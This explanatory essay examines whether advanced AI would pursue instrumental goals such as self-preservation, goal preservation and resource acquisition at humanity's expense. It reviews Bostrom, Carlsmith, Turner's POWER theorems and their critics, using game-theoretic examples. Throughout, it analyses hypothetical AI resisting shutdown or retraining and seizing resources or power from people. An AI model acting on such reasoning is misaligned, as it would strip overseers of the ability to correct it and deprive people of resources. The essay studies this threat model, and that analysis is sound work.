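# Would Advanced AI Pursue Its Instrumental Goals at Humanity's Expense?

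## What would it mean for an AI's goals to be zero-sum with ours?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a surgeon and a smuggler have different final goals, but both want money. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the thesis to argue that a very capable AI could be dangerous whatever its makers set it to do, because it would pursue things that people also need. The thesis doesn't settle whether the AI would have to take those things from people or whether both sides could do well, and much of the danger depends on this.

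Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. We can say that a chess program wants to win because it reliably chooses moves that help it win. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, similarly treats a party's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do and makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems.

### Different goals, the same means

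The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with a companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he reasons that such skill can serve any purpose. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach, or about calculating the decimals of pi. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open how likely any particular goal is and how hard it would be to give an AI a decent one.

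If an AI might want anything at all, predicting its conduct looks hopeless. Bostrom's reply is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can work for its goal next year, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.
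- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose final goals change will stop working for its present ones, so it has a reason to prevent the change. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this matters more than the survival of any one copy.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
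- Resource acquisition: almost any project can use more matter, energy and computing.

Bostrom allows exceptions to his list of instrumental goals. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to become smarter, and one that arrives after equally strong rivals have claimed all the resources may find none worth pursuing. Later writers often group all five under power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines power in much this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

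An AI's goals could conflict with ours without it hating anyone. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "the issue is not malice, but indifference". They imagine a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It has many strange aims, and living, happy and free people are not the best way to fulfil any of them. Bostrom argues that such an AI might still act against people because they might threaten it and because "they certainly constitute physical resources".

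A malicious AI would value our loss for its own sake, so its goals would directly oppose ours. An indifferent AI would gain only from what it took. If it could get the same thing elsewhere, or get more by leaving people alone, it would gain nothing from their loss. Anyone who argues from indifference rather than malice therefore has to explain why people would lose.

### Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum

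The term "zero-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Suppose an AI and a town draw on one power station that produces ten units of electricity, and each side values every unit equally.

| Outcome | AI | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Town keeps everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |

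This situation is zero-sum because whatever one party gains, the other loses. The payoffs measure what each party cares about, which may not match how much electricity it gets. Strictly, the situation is constant-sum, since the payoffs total ten, but subtracting five from each payoff makes the total zero without changing anyone's choices. More precisely, a two-party situation is zero-sum when, for any two outcomes or gambles over outcomes, one party prefers the first exactly when the other prefers the second. If *A* is the AI's payoff and *P* the people's, then *P* = *c* − *kA* for some fixed *c* and some positive *k*. Such complete opposition is an extreme case. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post on the formal theory of power, equates constant-sum games with "maximal misalignment between agents".

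Now let the AI be able to redesign the turbines so that the station yields fourteen units.

| Outcome | AI | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old turbines, even split | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New turbines, even split | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| New turbines, AI keeps most | 11 | 3 | 14 |

A situation is positive-sum when one available outcome is better for both parties than another, as seven each is better than five each. Even then, the town can end up with less than it started with, as it does in the last row, although the total has grown.

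Conduct is negative-sum if it destroys part of what the parties compete for, as war does. For example, a fight over the original ten units might destroy four of them.

| Outcome | AI | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no fight | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fight, AI wins | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fight, town wins | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose an AI and a town both want the same ten units of a resource, and fighting would destroy four and leave the winner with six. At even odds, each side can expect three units from fighting, so both would rather split the resource equally. An AI with a 90% chance of winning can expect 5.4 units, which is more than the five it would get from an equal split, so the waste alone may not deter it. But the town can expect only 0.6 units from that fight, so both sides would do better with a peaceful split that gave the AI seven units and the town three. A conflict that would waste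 part of the prize is therefore not zero-sum, however bitter it is, because both sides have an interest in avoiding the waste, whether or not they manage to.

### One plot of land

People who call the competition between humans and AI zero-sum may mean any of three things. They may mean that a good is rivalrous, so that one party cannot use it while another does. This is true of bread but not of a recipe, which any number of cooks can follow at once. They may mean that the good's total quantity is fixed, which is not true of bread, since bakers can make more. Or they may mean that the parties' preferences are strictly opposed, which is the only one of the three that makes a situation zero-sum.

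Land is rivalrous and, for most purposes, fixed in supply, but an AI and humans who both want it don't necessarily have opposed preferences about how to divide it. For example, say a hundred hectares are half sunny plateau and half fertile valley. An AI wants land for solar panels and values a plateau hectare at 3 and a valley hectare at 1. The people who live there want to grow food, so they value a plateau hectare at 1 and a valley hectare at 3. If each side gets half of the plateau and half of the valley, each has land it values at 100. If the AI gets the whole plateau and the people get the whole valley, each has land it values at 150, even though the total area is the same and each hectare still has only one user.

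Even if all hundred hectares are alike, an AI could take sixty without making the people worse off, provided that the other forty feed everyone and the people have no use for more. A goal like theirs is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fulfils it completely, or nearly so.

A party may also care how the other fares. Mohseni's model has one fixed unit of resources, of which people get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The AI's payoff is

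*u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = (1 − α) *G*(*x*) + α *u*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)

where *G* is what the AI achieves for its own goal, *u*<sub>H</sub> is the human payoff, and α, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the AI shares human interests. At α = 1 the two sides want exactly the same thing, and the fixed total gives them nothing to fight about. At α = 0, an AI that needs no human help does better with every cut in the human share, so the two sides disagree about every division.

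Between those ends, the outcome depends heavily on how much the AI can do with its resources. For an AI that needs nothing from people, Mohseni's formulas reduce to *G* = κ(1 − *x*) and *u*<sub>H</sub> = 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. If α is one half, *s* is 4 and κ is 1, the AI's payoff is highest when people hold about 35 per cent of the total, so it would leave them that much unprompted. If κ rises to 100 and the other values stay the same, its payoff is highest when people hold nothing. The numbers are only illustrative, and the value of α has meaning only relative to the units used to measure the two payoffs. Still, they show how a fixed amount of concern for people can be outweighed as the rewards of ignoring it grow. Mohseni's conclusion that the alignment required approaches perfection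 depends on the premise that, for an AI with insatiable goals, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the AI, relative to its worth to people, as capability grows.

### The pessimistic argument

With these distinctions in place, the case for expecting an AI to pursue its instrumental goals at people's expense comes down to five premises:

1. The AI pursues the convergent means, such as resources and freedom from interference.
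2. Those means are rivalrous, so that what it uses people cannot.
3. Its appetite for them does not soon run out.
4. Taking them serves its goals better than dealing for them.
5. It can succeed if it tries.

If all five hold, people lose things they need. In the extreme case, the result is disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive.

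Carlsmith's better-known argument has six premises. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but look attractive anyway. Fourth, some of the latter seek power and do harm on the order of a trillion dollars or more. Fifth, the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, this is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent by May 2022. The five premises are narrower in scope. They assume that a capable AI with goals of its own exists, and state what would have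 to be true for its search for power to seriously harm people.

The conclusion that an advanced AI would pursue its instrumental goals at humanity's expense depends on every step of the argument. One step is from finding something useful to pursuing it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Philosophers who doubt instrumental convergence mostly doubt this step. Another step is from pursuing something to depriving others of it. An AI that wants knowledge can learn a theorem without taking it from anyone, though the computers it uses to do so could be ones that people need.

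A goal that sounds modest can still give an AI reason to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check that there really are 32, with each check adding a little less confidence than the one before. But Bostrom says this holds only if acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. The hundredth recount is worth almost nothing to the AI, so its motive to continue would be weak, and even a small downside should be enough to deter it.

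Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the AI gaining more by taking what it wants than by bargaining with people. His pi-calculating AI cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turns on them once it expects to get more by destroying them. An AI with the same final goal that never reached that point would keep cooperating. An AI that would gain by taking but is too weak to do so has reason to bargain or wait.

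These premises are not independent. Greater capability makes an AI more likely to succeed, and also makes taking what it wants easier relative to bargaining for it. Someone who gives each premise even odds should not multiply them to get a 1 in 32 chance, because the circumstances that make one premise true tend to make others true as well.

Full zero-sum opposition is not among the five, and the argument doesn't need it. In the hundred-hectare example, the sensible division gives the AI 150 and the people 150, while seizing everything gives the AI 200 and the people nothing. Both sides could gain from sharing, but an AI strong enough to ignore the people still does best for its own goals by seizing everything. The argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about the human power to override an AI, likewise requires only that people be a liability to whatever the AI is trying to do, not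 that the AI dislike them. Humans and AI could both gain from cooperation, but that doesn't refute the pessimist, because the AI might gain even more by taking everything.

Even if the AI preferred a deal, people could end up worse off than if it had never existed. Mohseni distinguishes what a party had before the two sides met from what it would have if talks broke down. Bargaining guarantees a party only the second. In the model, people's payoff before AI is about 0.63. If a breakdown in talks would halve that, they do better to accept anything above 0.32. A settlement that gave them 0.4 would be peaceful and acceptable to both sides, but it would leave people with less than they had before AI.

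The premise of rivalry, perhaps the easiest of the five to take for granted, is plainly true of land and energy but less clearly true of power in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but notes that his analysis leaves open how far, and when, power is "rivalrous or zero-sum". He describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not give way, since one person can then secure an outcome only if the others cannot block it.

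## Which instrumental goals are likely, and which would cost people something?

The word "power" covers things as different as a theorem and a power station, so it is easier to see what people would lose by considering Bostrom's five instrumental goals one at a time. Suppose a mathematics institute asks an AI to prove a conjecture about prime numbers and lends it a hundred processors in a computing centre that biologists and weather forecasters also use. The AI's final goal is a correct proof. Staying in operation, keeping that goal, learning more mathematics, writing faster software and getting more processors would all help. But the AI wouldn't necessarily pursue all five, and other people wouldn't necessarily lose anything if it did.

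### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, many agents would pursue them. Thorstad calls the premise Goal Realization and the conclusion Goal Pursuit, and denies that the first implies the second. An agent's other goals can keep it from pursuing something useful, as with the bank he wouldn't rob. The AI at the institute might want the proof and also want to keep to the rules for sharing processors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival. Even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, we can't conclude that the agent will probably pursue it unless we know its other goals and how much weight each one has.

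Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would seek these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people, for example, want some money, but very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe must establish this stronger claim, and showing that resources are useful isn't enough to do so.

Even an agent with a single goal has to weigh what it would give up to pursue something. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). In an earlier draft of the paper, he observes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and might well fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could get such things easily. Gallow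 answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about the AI's costs is a claim about its desires, and the orthogonality thesis gives us reason not to guess at those. This seems only half right. An AI that can earn a million dollars in an hour instead of a year gives up less of whatever else it might have done with the time, and we can know that without knowing what that is.

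### Random goals

Gallow grants Bostrom a good deal before testing the list. He supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices they would favour. He models a desire by assigning a number to every complete way the world might go, with higher numbers for those the AI likes better. The draw favours no outcome, and how much the AI likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the others. On these assumptions, the AI is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, yet Gallow still finds three biases.

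One tendency is to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to fall near the middle, so a sure thing is more often the best option (and more often the worst). The effect is modest. In one illustration with three acts, the AI chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

The AI would also be biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose that it will later choose between A and B, and that changing its desires would make it choose B. If it keeps its present desires, it can pick whichever it now prefers. Gallow lets the AI care about the change itself too, so it assigns separate values to getting A without the change, B without the change, and B with the change. If all three values are drawn at random from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the highest belongs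 to an outcome without the change, in which case the AI keeps its desires.

The last is towards choices that leave more options open. Suppose an AI is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. Nine of its ten possible plans start with waiting, so an AI with random preferences waits on the first day nine times in ten.

Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He also warns against reading too much into the biases he does find. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

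A reader commented on Gallow's draft that none of his models contains an action resembling gathering resources or improving technology, so they could hardly show a bias towards such actions. In a simplified version of the reader's example, an AI has ten moves to turn a dial from zero as close as it can to a target, a whole number from 1 to 100. Each move turns the dial by up to one unit, but the AI can use its first move to get a better motor, after which each move turns the dial by up to ten. It can reach 10 without the motor and 90 with it. Getting the motor is therefore the better first move for ninety of the hundred targets and no worse for the other ten. Gallow's proof of even odds compares one complete plan with another, and the reader's point was that comparing complete plans reveals little about how the best ones begin.

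Gallow replied that two of his biases conflict in such cases. One favours gathering power because more plans start that way, but the other counts against it because those plans may leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader answered that the motor would still be useful even if one removed both effects by making the world predictable and keeping the number of available moves the same.

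Much of this disagreement depends on what the random goals are about. Gallow lets the AI care about everything that happens, including its own acts, so the AI is as likely to dislike buying motors as to want the dial at 70. The AI in the objection cares only about the state of the world it is working on. Developers who reward a system for correct proofs or working programs are probably pushing it towards goals about results, which favours the objection. But anyone who appeals to training is no longer treating the AI's goals as random, and will have to consider what other goals training might have produced.

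Tarsney also starts from random goals, but reaches a stronger conclusion about power than Gallow does. He counts an agent as having more power in a situation if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of odds over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything another does and something more, and almost certain to choose it if it widens the range in every direction. Survival, information and all-purpose resources such as money and energy roughly fit this description.

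Real options can seldom be compared so easily, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In the first situation, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome prefers the first situation, where it can rule out the bad one, while an agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where it can make that outcome more likely. Ranking either situation as more powerful would wrongly predict one agent's choice, so we can't predict what an agent will choose here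 without knowing something about its goals.

### Self-preservation

The institute's AI can't finish its proof once someone has switched it off. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a logical consequence of having such a goal, which requires no theory about how minds generally behave. If a goal needs the AI to run for some period, shutting it down sooner makes success less likely. This makes survival an easy case for instrumental convergence, but the argument covers only goals that need this particular AI to keep running. If the institute has a second AI that would take over the notes and finish just as soon, the first loses almost nothing by stopping. Once the proof is done and checked, its goal gives it hardly any reason to keep running.

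Gallow shows that his third bias can lead an AI to risk its own survival. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Far more of its possible plans start by playing than by taking the safe option, so with random desires, and other things equal, it will probably play. Tarsney's separate argument for survival is that an agent that stays alive can always do nothing, so it can get whatever would have happened had it died, and usually a great deal else. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation, since people might well treat an idle AI differently from one that no longer exists.

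While the institute wants the AI to keep working, the AI's survival takes nothing from people except the processors and electricity it uses. Their interests conflict when the institute wants to switch the AI off and the AI would do better to stay on. If those are the only two outcomes, the situation is strictly zero-sum, because anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, and neither side can gain unless the other loses.

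In practice there are usually other outcomes. The institute could let the AI finish the lemma it is working on, save its state and restart it next month, or pass its notes to a successor. Both sides might prefer any of these to a struggle over the off switch. If the institute wants to stop the AI because it mistakenly thinks the proof has gone wrong, the AI could show it the proof. The two sides are almost completely opposed only when people have good reason to stop the AI from ever reaching its goal.

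People also stand to lose much more than the electricity. An institute that can't switch its AI off has lost its remedy for anything else the AI does wrong, including taking processors from the biologists. Bostrom thinks an AI might have reason to act against people partly because they could threaten both it and its goals. But Thorstad points out that a tendency to resist shutdown doesn't show that an AI is trying to disempower anyone. Theorists mostly need that tendency to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking power. To argue that an AI would disempower humanity to survive, one would have to show that it saw this as necessary for staying on, when it might instead make itself useful or copy itself elsewhere.

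### Goal-content integrity

If the institute retrains its AI to forecast the weather, the AI will stop looking for the proof, so its current goal gives it a reason to avoid retraining. Among Bostrom's five instrumental goals, preserving one's final goals has the widest support, since even Gallow finds a bias towards it in many simple decisions. Bostrom nonetheless lists several circumstances in which an agent would change its own final goals. Storing and processing a goal that will almost never matter may take more resources than the goal is worth. Other parties may care what the agent's goals are and reward it for changing them. The exception most relevant to people is that an agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. Bostrom suggests that it could then adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change.

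In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure of this kind, because once the agent does so, it no longer has the goal. If they are right, an AI that let the institute retrain it would not be making a mistake.

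How an AI chooses, though, matters more for predicting what it will do than whether it would be making a mistake. Suppose the institute's AI picks its actions by estimating which of them make a proof more likely. Allowing itself to be retrained will score badly on that estimate, so the AI will tend to pick something else. Southan and colleagues give a reason to think that a perfectly rational agent could be indifferent to having its goals changed, so it may be possible to build one that is, but they give no reason to expect indifference from an AI that nobody designed to have it.

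As with survival, the AI's attachment to its goal does people no harm until they want to change the goal, and then their interests and the AI's are nearly opposed. People are most likely to want the change when the goal was wrong to begin with, so the conflict is worst with a misaligned AI, which is also when people most need to win. Some of these conflicts can be resolved easily by copying the AI. The institute could retrain one copy to forecast the weather and leave another to work on primes. That won't help if people object to any AI having the original goal, as they would if it were dangerous.

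### Cognitive enhancement

Getting better at mathematics is almost all of the institute's task, so its AI has a strong reason to do it. An AI with a different task may have little or no reason to make itself smarter. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Any time it spent making itself smarter would delay the milk. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

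Agents seem more likely to seek information than greater intelligence, because they can always ignore what they learn. Tarsney uses this to argue that free information never narrows an agent's options. But information is rarely free, and an agent that improves itself may not know what it will choose afterwards. Gallow sees this uncertainty as a reason to expect slightly less self-improvement from an agent with random desires. Bostrom thinks the motive for self-improvement would be very strong in the special case where an AI has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it prefers.

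An AI can gain knowledge without leaving less for anyone else, which isn't true of the processors it uses to get it. If it publishes a lemma, everyone gains. But knowledge can also hurt people by what it lets the AI do to them. If the AI learns the computing centre's passwords, the staff still know them but lose the security they provided. Skill at persuasion or at predicting how the staff will react can hurt them in the same way. Such knowledge does little harm as long as the AI and people have nothing to fight about, and a great deal if they do.

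### Technological perfection

An AI with one short task might not develop better technology, since new tools take time to build and learn. One with years of work ahead has more reason to, because it has longer to benefit from them. Bostrom notes that even an AI without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It may have no use for the technology, developing it may take more resources than it would return, or the result may threaten the AI's own stability.

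Both sides can use a design at once, just as they can a lemma, and better technology can ease the competition for things they can't share. If the institute's AI invents a search method that works twice as fast, it can do the same job on fifty processors and leave the other fifty to the biologists. Whether it would give them up depends on its final goal. If it wants only this one proof, it has little use for the spare processors. But if it wants to prove as many theorems as possible, it now gets twice as much from every processor, so it has more to gain than before from taking the forecasters' share too.

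New technology can also leave people worse off even when nobody takes anything from them. Bostrom gives the example of the Luddites, the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made cloth more cheaply but made the weavers' skills obsolete, and he thinks the weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them.

### Resource acquisition

Acquiring resources is the instrumental goal that would most clearly harm people, because any processors, energy or land an AI uses are unavailable to them. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources under an extremely wide range of final goals. Even if it cared only about one planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to defend that planet or to build computers that planned its affairs better. He expects expansion to eventually require very few resources, since one self-copying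 spacecraft could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks this kind of argument overlooks that an instrumental reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none. That reason is harmless unless the agent has to choose between those two options, and people could prevent that choice by making moderate amounts easy to get. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, Sharadin would be as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum at the corner shop with one dollar as with a million.

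Bostrom could reply that the million helps a little, since it would pay for a taxi to another shop if the first had run out. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak even where they exist. As with the endless recounts of 32 paperclips, a small drawback would outweigh them. So he and Bostrom disagree partly about how easily a superintelligence could get resources, and what it would risk in getting them.

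A goal without an end point, such as proving as many theorems as possible, gives more reason for concern, because the AI could always use more resources. Sharadin replies that having extreme resources is different from trying to get them. Seizing the whole computing centre is harder than asking for ten more processors and can fail in worse ways, for instance if the staff notice and switch the AI off. An AI that wanted endless theorems might therefore prove more of them by seeking fewer resources. This is a good argument about an AI that could fail, but it weakens as the AI becomes more capable and would offer little reassurance about one that was almost sure to succeed.

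Tarsney draws a similar division, based on how much power an agent could gain. Nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that choose whatever has the best expected result by their own standards. The exceptions are agents that already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to seek power. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting how an AI would behave in a world of many strong parties, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and trying for it is risky.

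An AI may also want power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a nation-state, which can seek power and still give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. And the AI may be able to get the resources it wants from places where people have no use for them, depending on how much matter and energy it can reach.

The table rates each instrumental goal for an AI whose final goal takes some time to achieve and is otherwise unknown.

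| Instrumental goal | How likely an AI is to pursue it | What the pursuit would cost people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Likely while its goal needs it to keep running; less so if a successor would finish the work | Little while people want it on; a nearly direct conflict, with high stakes, when they want it off |
| Goal-content integrity | Likely, except where a change would win trust or the AI's design makes it indifferent | Nothing while people are content with its goals; a nearly direct conflict when they want to change them |
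| Cognitive enhancement | Likely for hard or open-ended tasks; unlikely for quick and easy ones | Nothing for the knowledge itself; some computing time; a weaker position if the two sides come into conflict |
| Technological perfection | Fairly likely for long or large tasks | Nothing for the designs themselves; their use may free resources for people or do harm |
| Resource acquisition, moderate amounts | Likely for most goals | Whatever people would have done with the same resources, which may be little |
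| Resource acquisition, extreme amounts | Likely if its goal is open-ended and it expects to succeed cheaply; otherwise doubtful | Potentially everything people need, unless the AI gets its resources elsewhere or leaves people enough |

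## Does one agent's gain in power mean another's loss?

All five of Bostrom's instrumental goals would give an AI more power. An AI that seizes a computing centre takes it from someone else, but an AI can learn a theorem without taking anything from anyone. The question is hard partly because people use the word "power" for two things. Power to do something is an ability. Someone who learns to swim can cross a river without making it harder for anyone else to cross. Power over people is the ability to decide what they do or what happens to them. A family that owns the only bridge has power over neighbours who can't swim. If the neighbours learn to swim, they gain the power to cross and the family loses its power over them, but the family can still cross as easily as before.

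Theorists of instrumental convergence mostly use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's own goals, while people who fear an AI takeover mean control over what others can do. To connect the two, one has to show that an AI better able to achieve its goals would leave people less able to achieve theirs. A few researchers have tried to find out when this happens, using game theory and very small simulated worlds.

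### POWER for a single agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the ability to achieve many goals into a number, which they write in capitals as POWER. Imagine an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be. It has a lot of POWER in a given position if, averaged over all the goals it might turn out to have, it could do well from there. The formula is

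POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *s* is the agent's present state and *R*(*s*) is the reward its goal gives for being in that state. *V*<sub>best</sub>(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly for that goal. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent has no control over where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the fraction in front puts the total on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

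Suppose each state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can immediately settle in either of two states will pick the better one, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the best averages 9/10. More options mean more POWER, but each new option adds less than the one before.

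Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, seeking POWER is best for an agent under most goals. For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to it, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome is behind the door. The theorem generalises this count. If one choice offers a copy of everything another offers and something more, at least as many orderings of the values favour the larger choice as favour the smaller one. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single state, so most goals, in this sense of "most", favour staying on.

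Thorstad's main objection is that we learn little about the values an agent will actually have by shuffling them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those numbers were swapped, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with them swapped. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

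Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we set up the model. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has five states and there are still two rooms behind the door, the best of the seven places will be in Dreamland in five cases out of seven. Most agents should then choose to go there. If they really would, the danger is easy to remove. But perhaps a clever agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another and value all five states about equally. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown, which relies on that number, is weakened too.

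The objection seems right if "most goals" means "probably the goal this AI will have", but it doesn't show that training will produce better goals. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence with reasonably good training data would learn enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, but that claim needs separate evidence. Turner and colleagues left extending their theory from perfect agents to trained ones to future work. Turner has since warned readers of his related work against thinking of a reward function as specifying an AI's goal, because rewards in training shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it seeks.

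The theorem covers only one agent's options, so it doesn't show whether that agent's gain in power is another's loss. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad points out that an agent might just as well seek POWER because it wants to save the whales.

### POWER among several players

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends the measure to situations with more than one agent. It uses a game in which each player learns its own goal, and then all the players choose an action without seeing the others' choices. What a player can achieve depends on what the others do. On a team project, for example, you have the most POWER if your colleagues do whatever you want, and the least if they sabotage everything you try.

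To calculate a player's POWER, we hold the other players' strategies fixed and find the player's best reply for each goal it might have. POWER is the average reward from those best replies:

POWER<sub>*i*</sub> = average over player *i*'s goals of [the highest expected reward *i* could get by changing only its own action]

Power here means what a player could get, which may be more than it does get. Two chess beginners can both have the power to win, since either could beat the other by playing well, even though they can't both win.

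Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player makes its best reply to the others for every goal it might have.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best reply earns at least as much as its current play, so its POWER is at least as large as the reward it expects. The players' expected rewards add up to the constant, so their POWER must add up to at least the constant. The two sums are equal only if everyone is making a best reply, meaning that no player could do better by changing its action. If someone is making a mistake, the sum of POWER is larger because the lost reward counts twice, once for the player who could recover it by playing better and once for an opponent who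 could take advantage of the mistake.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins one point from the mismatcher if the coins are the same, and loses one point if they differ, so the rewards always add up to zero.

| How they play | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher shows each side half the time; mismatcher shows heads three times in four | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
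| Both show each side half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both players always show heads, the matcher wins every round, and the mismatcher could win by switching to tails. Each player's best reply therefore earns one point, so their POWER adds up to 2. If the mismatcher shows heads three times in four, the matcher can average half a point a round by always showing heads. When both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can average more than zero.

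Both players lose a point of POWER between the top row of the table and the bottom row. So even in a zero-sum game, one player's loss of POWER need not be another's gain. A player's POWER depends on how the others play, and playing better yourself only removes mistakes that they could have exploited. The players' total POWER stays fixed only when everyone is making best replies, and then any change that gives one side more POWER must leave the other with less.

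Stavrianos and Turner suggest that power therefore becomes scarcer as agents become smarter and miss fewer opportunities. A capable AI whose goals oppose ours would make few mistakes for people to exploit, and would exploit most of the mistakes people make. But the theorem assumes opposed goals, so it can't show that an AI's goals and ours are opposed.

Suppose we change only the goals in matching pennies, so that both players win a point when the coins match and both lose a point when they don't. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, as before, and the sum is again 2. But this time neither player is making a mistake, so the sum needn't shrink as they get better at the game.

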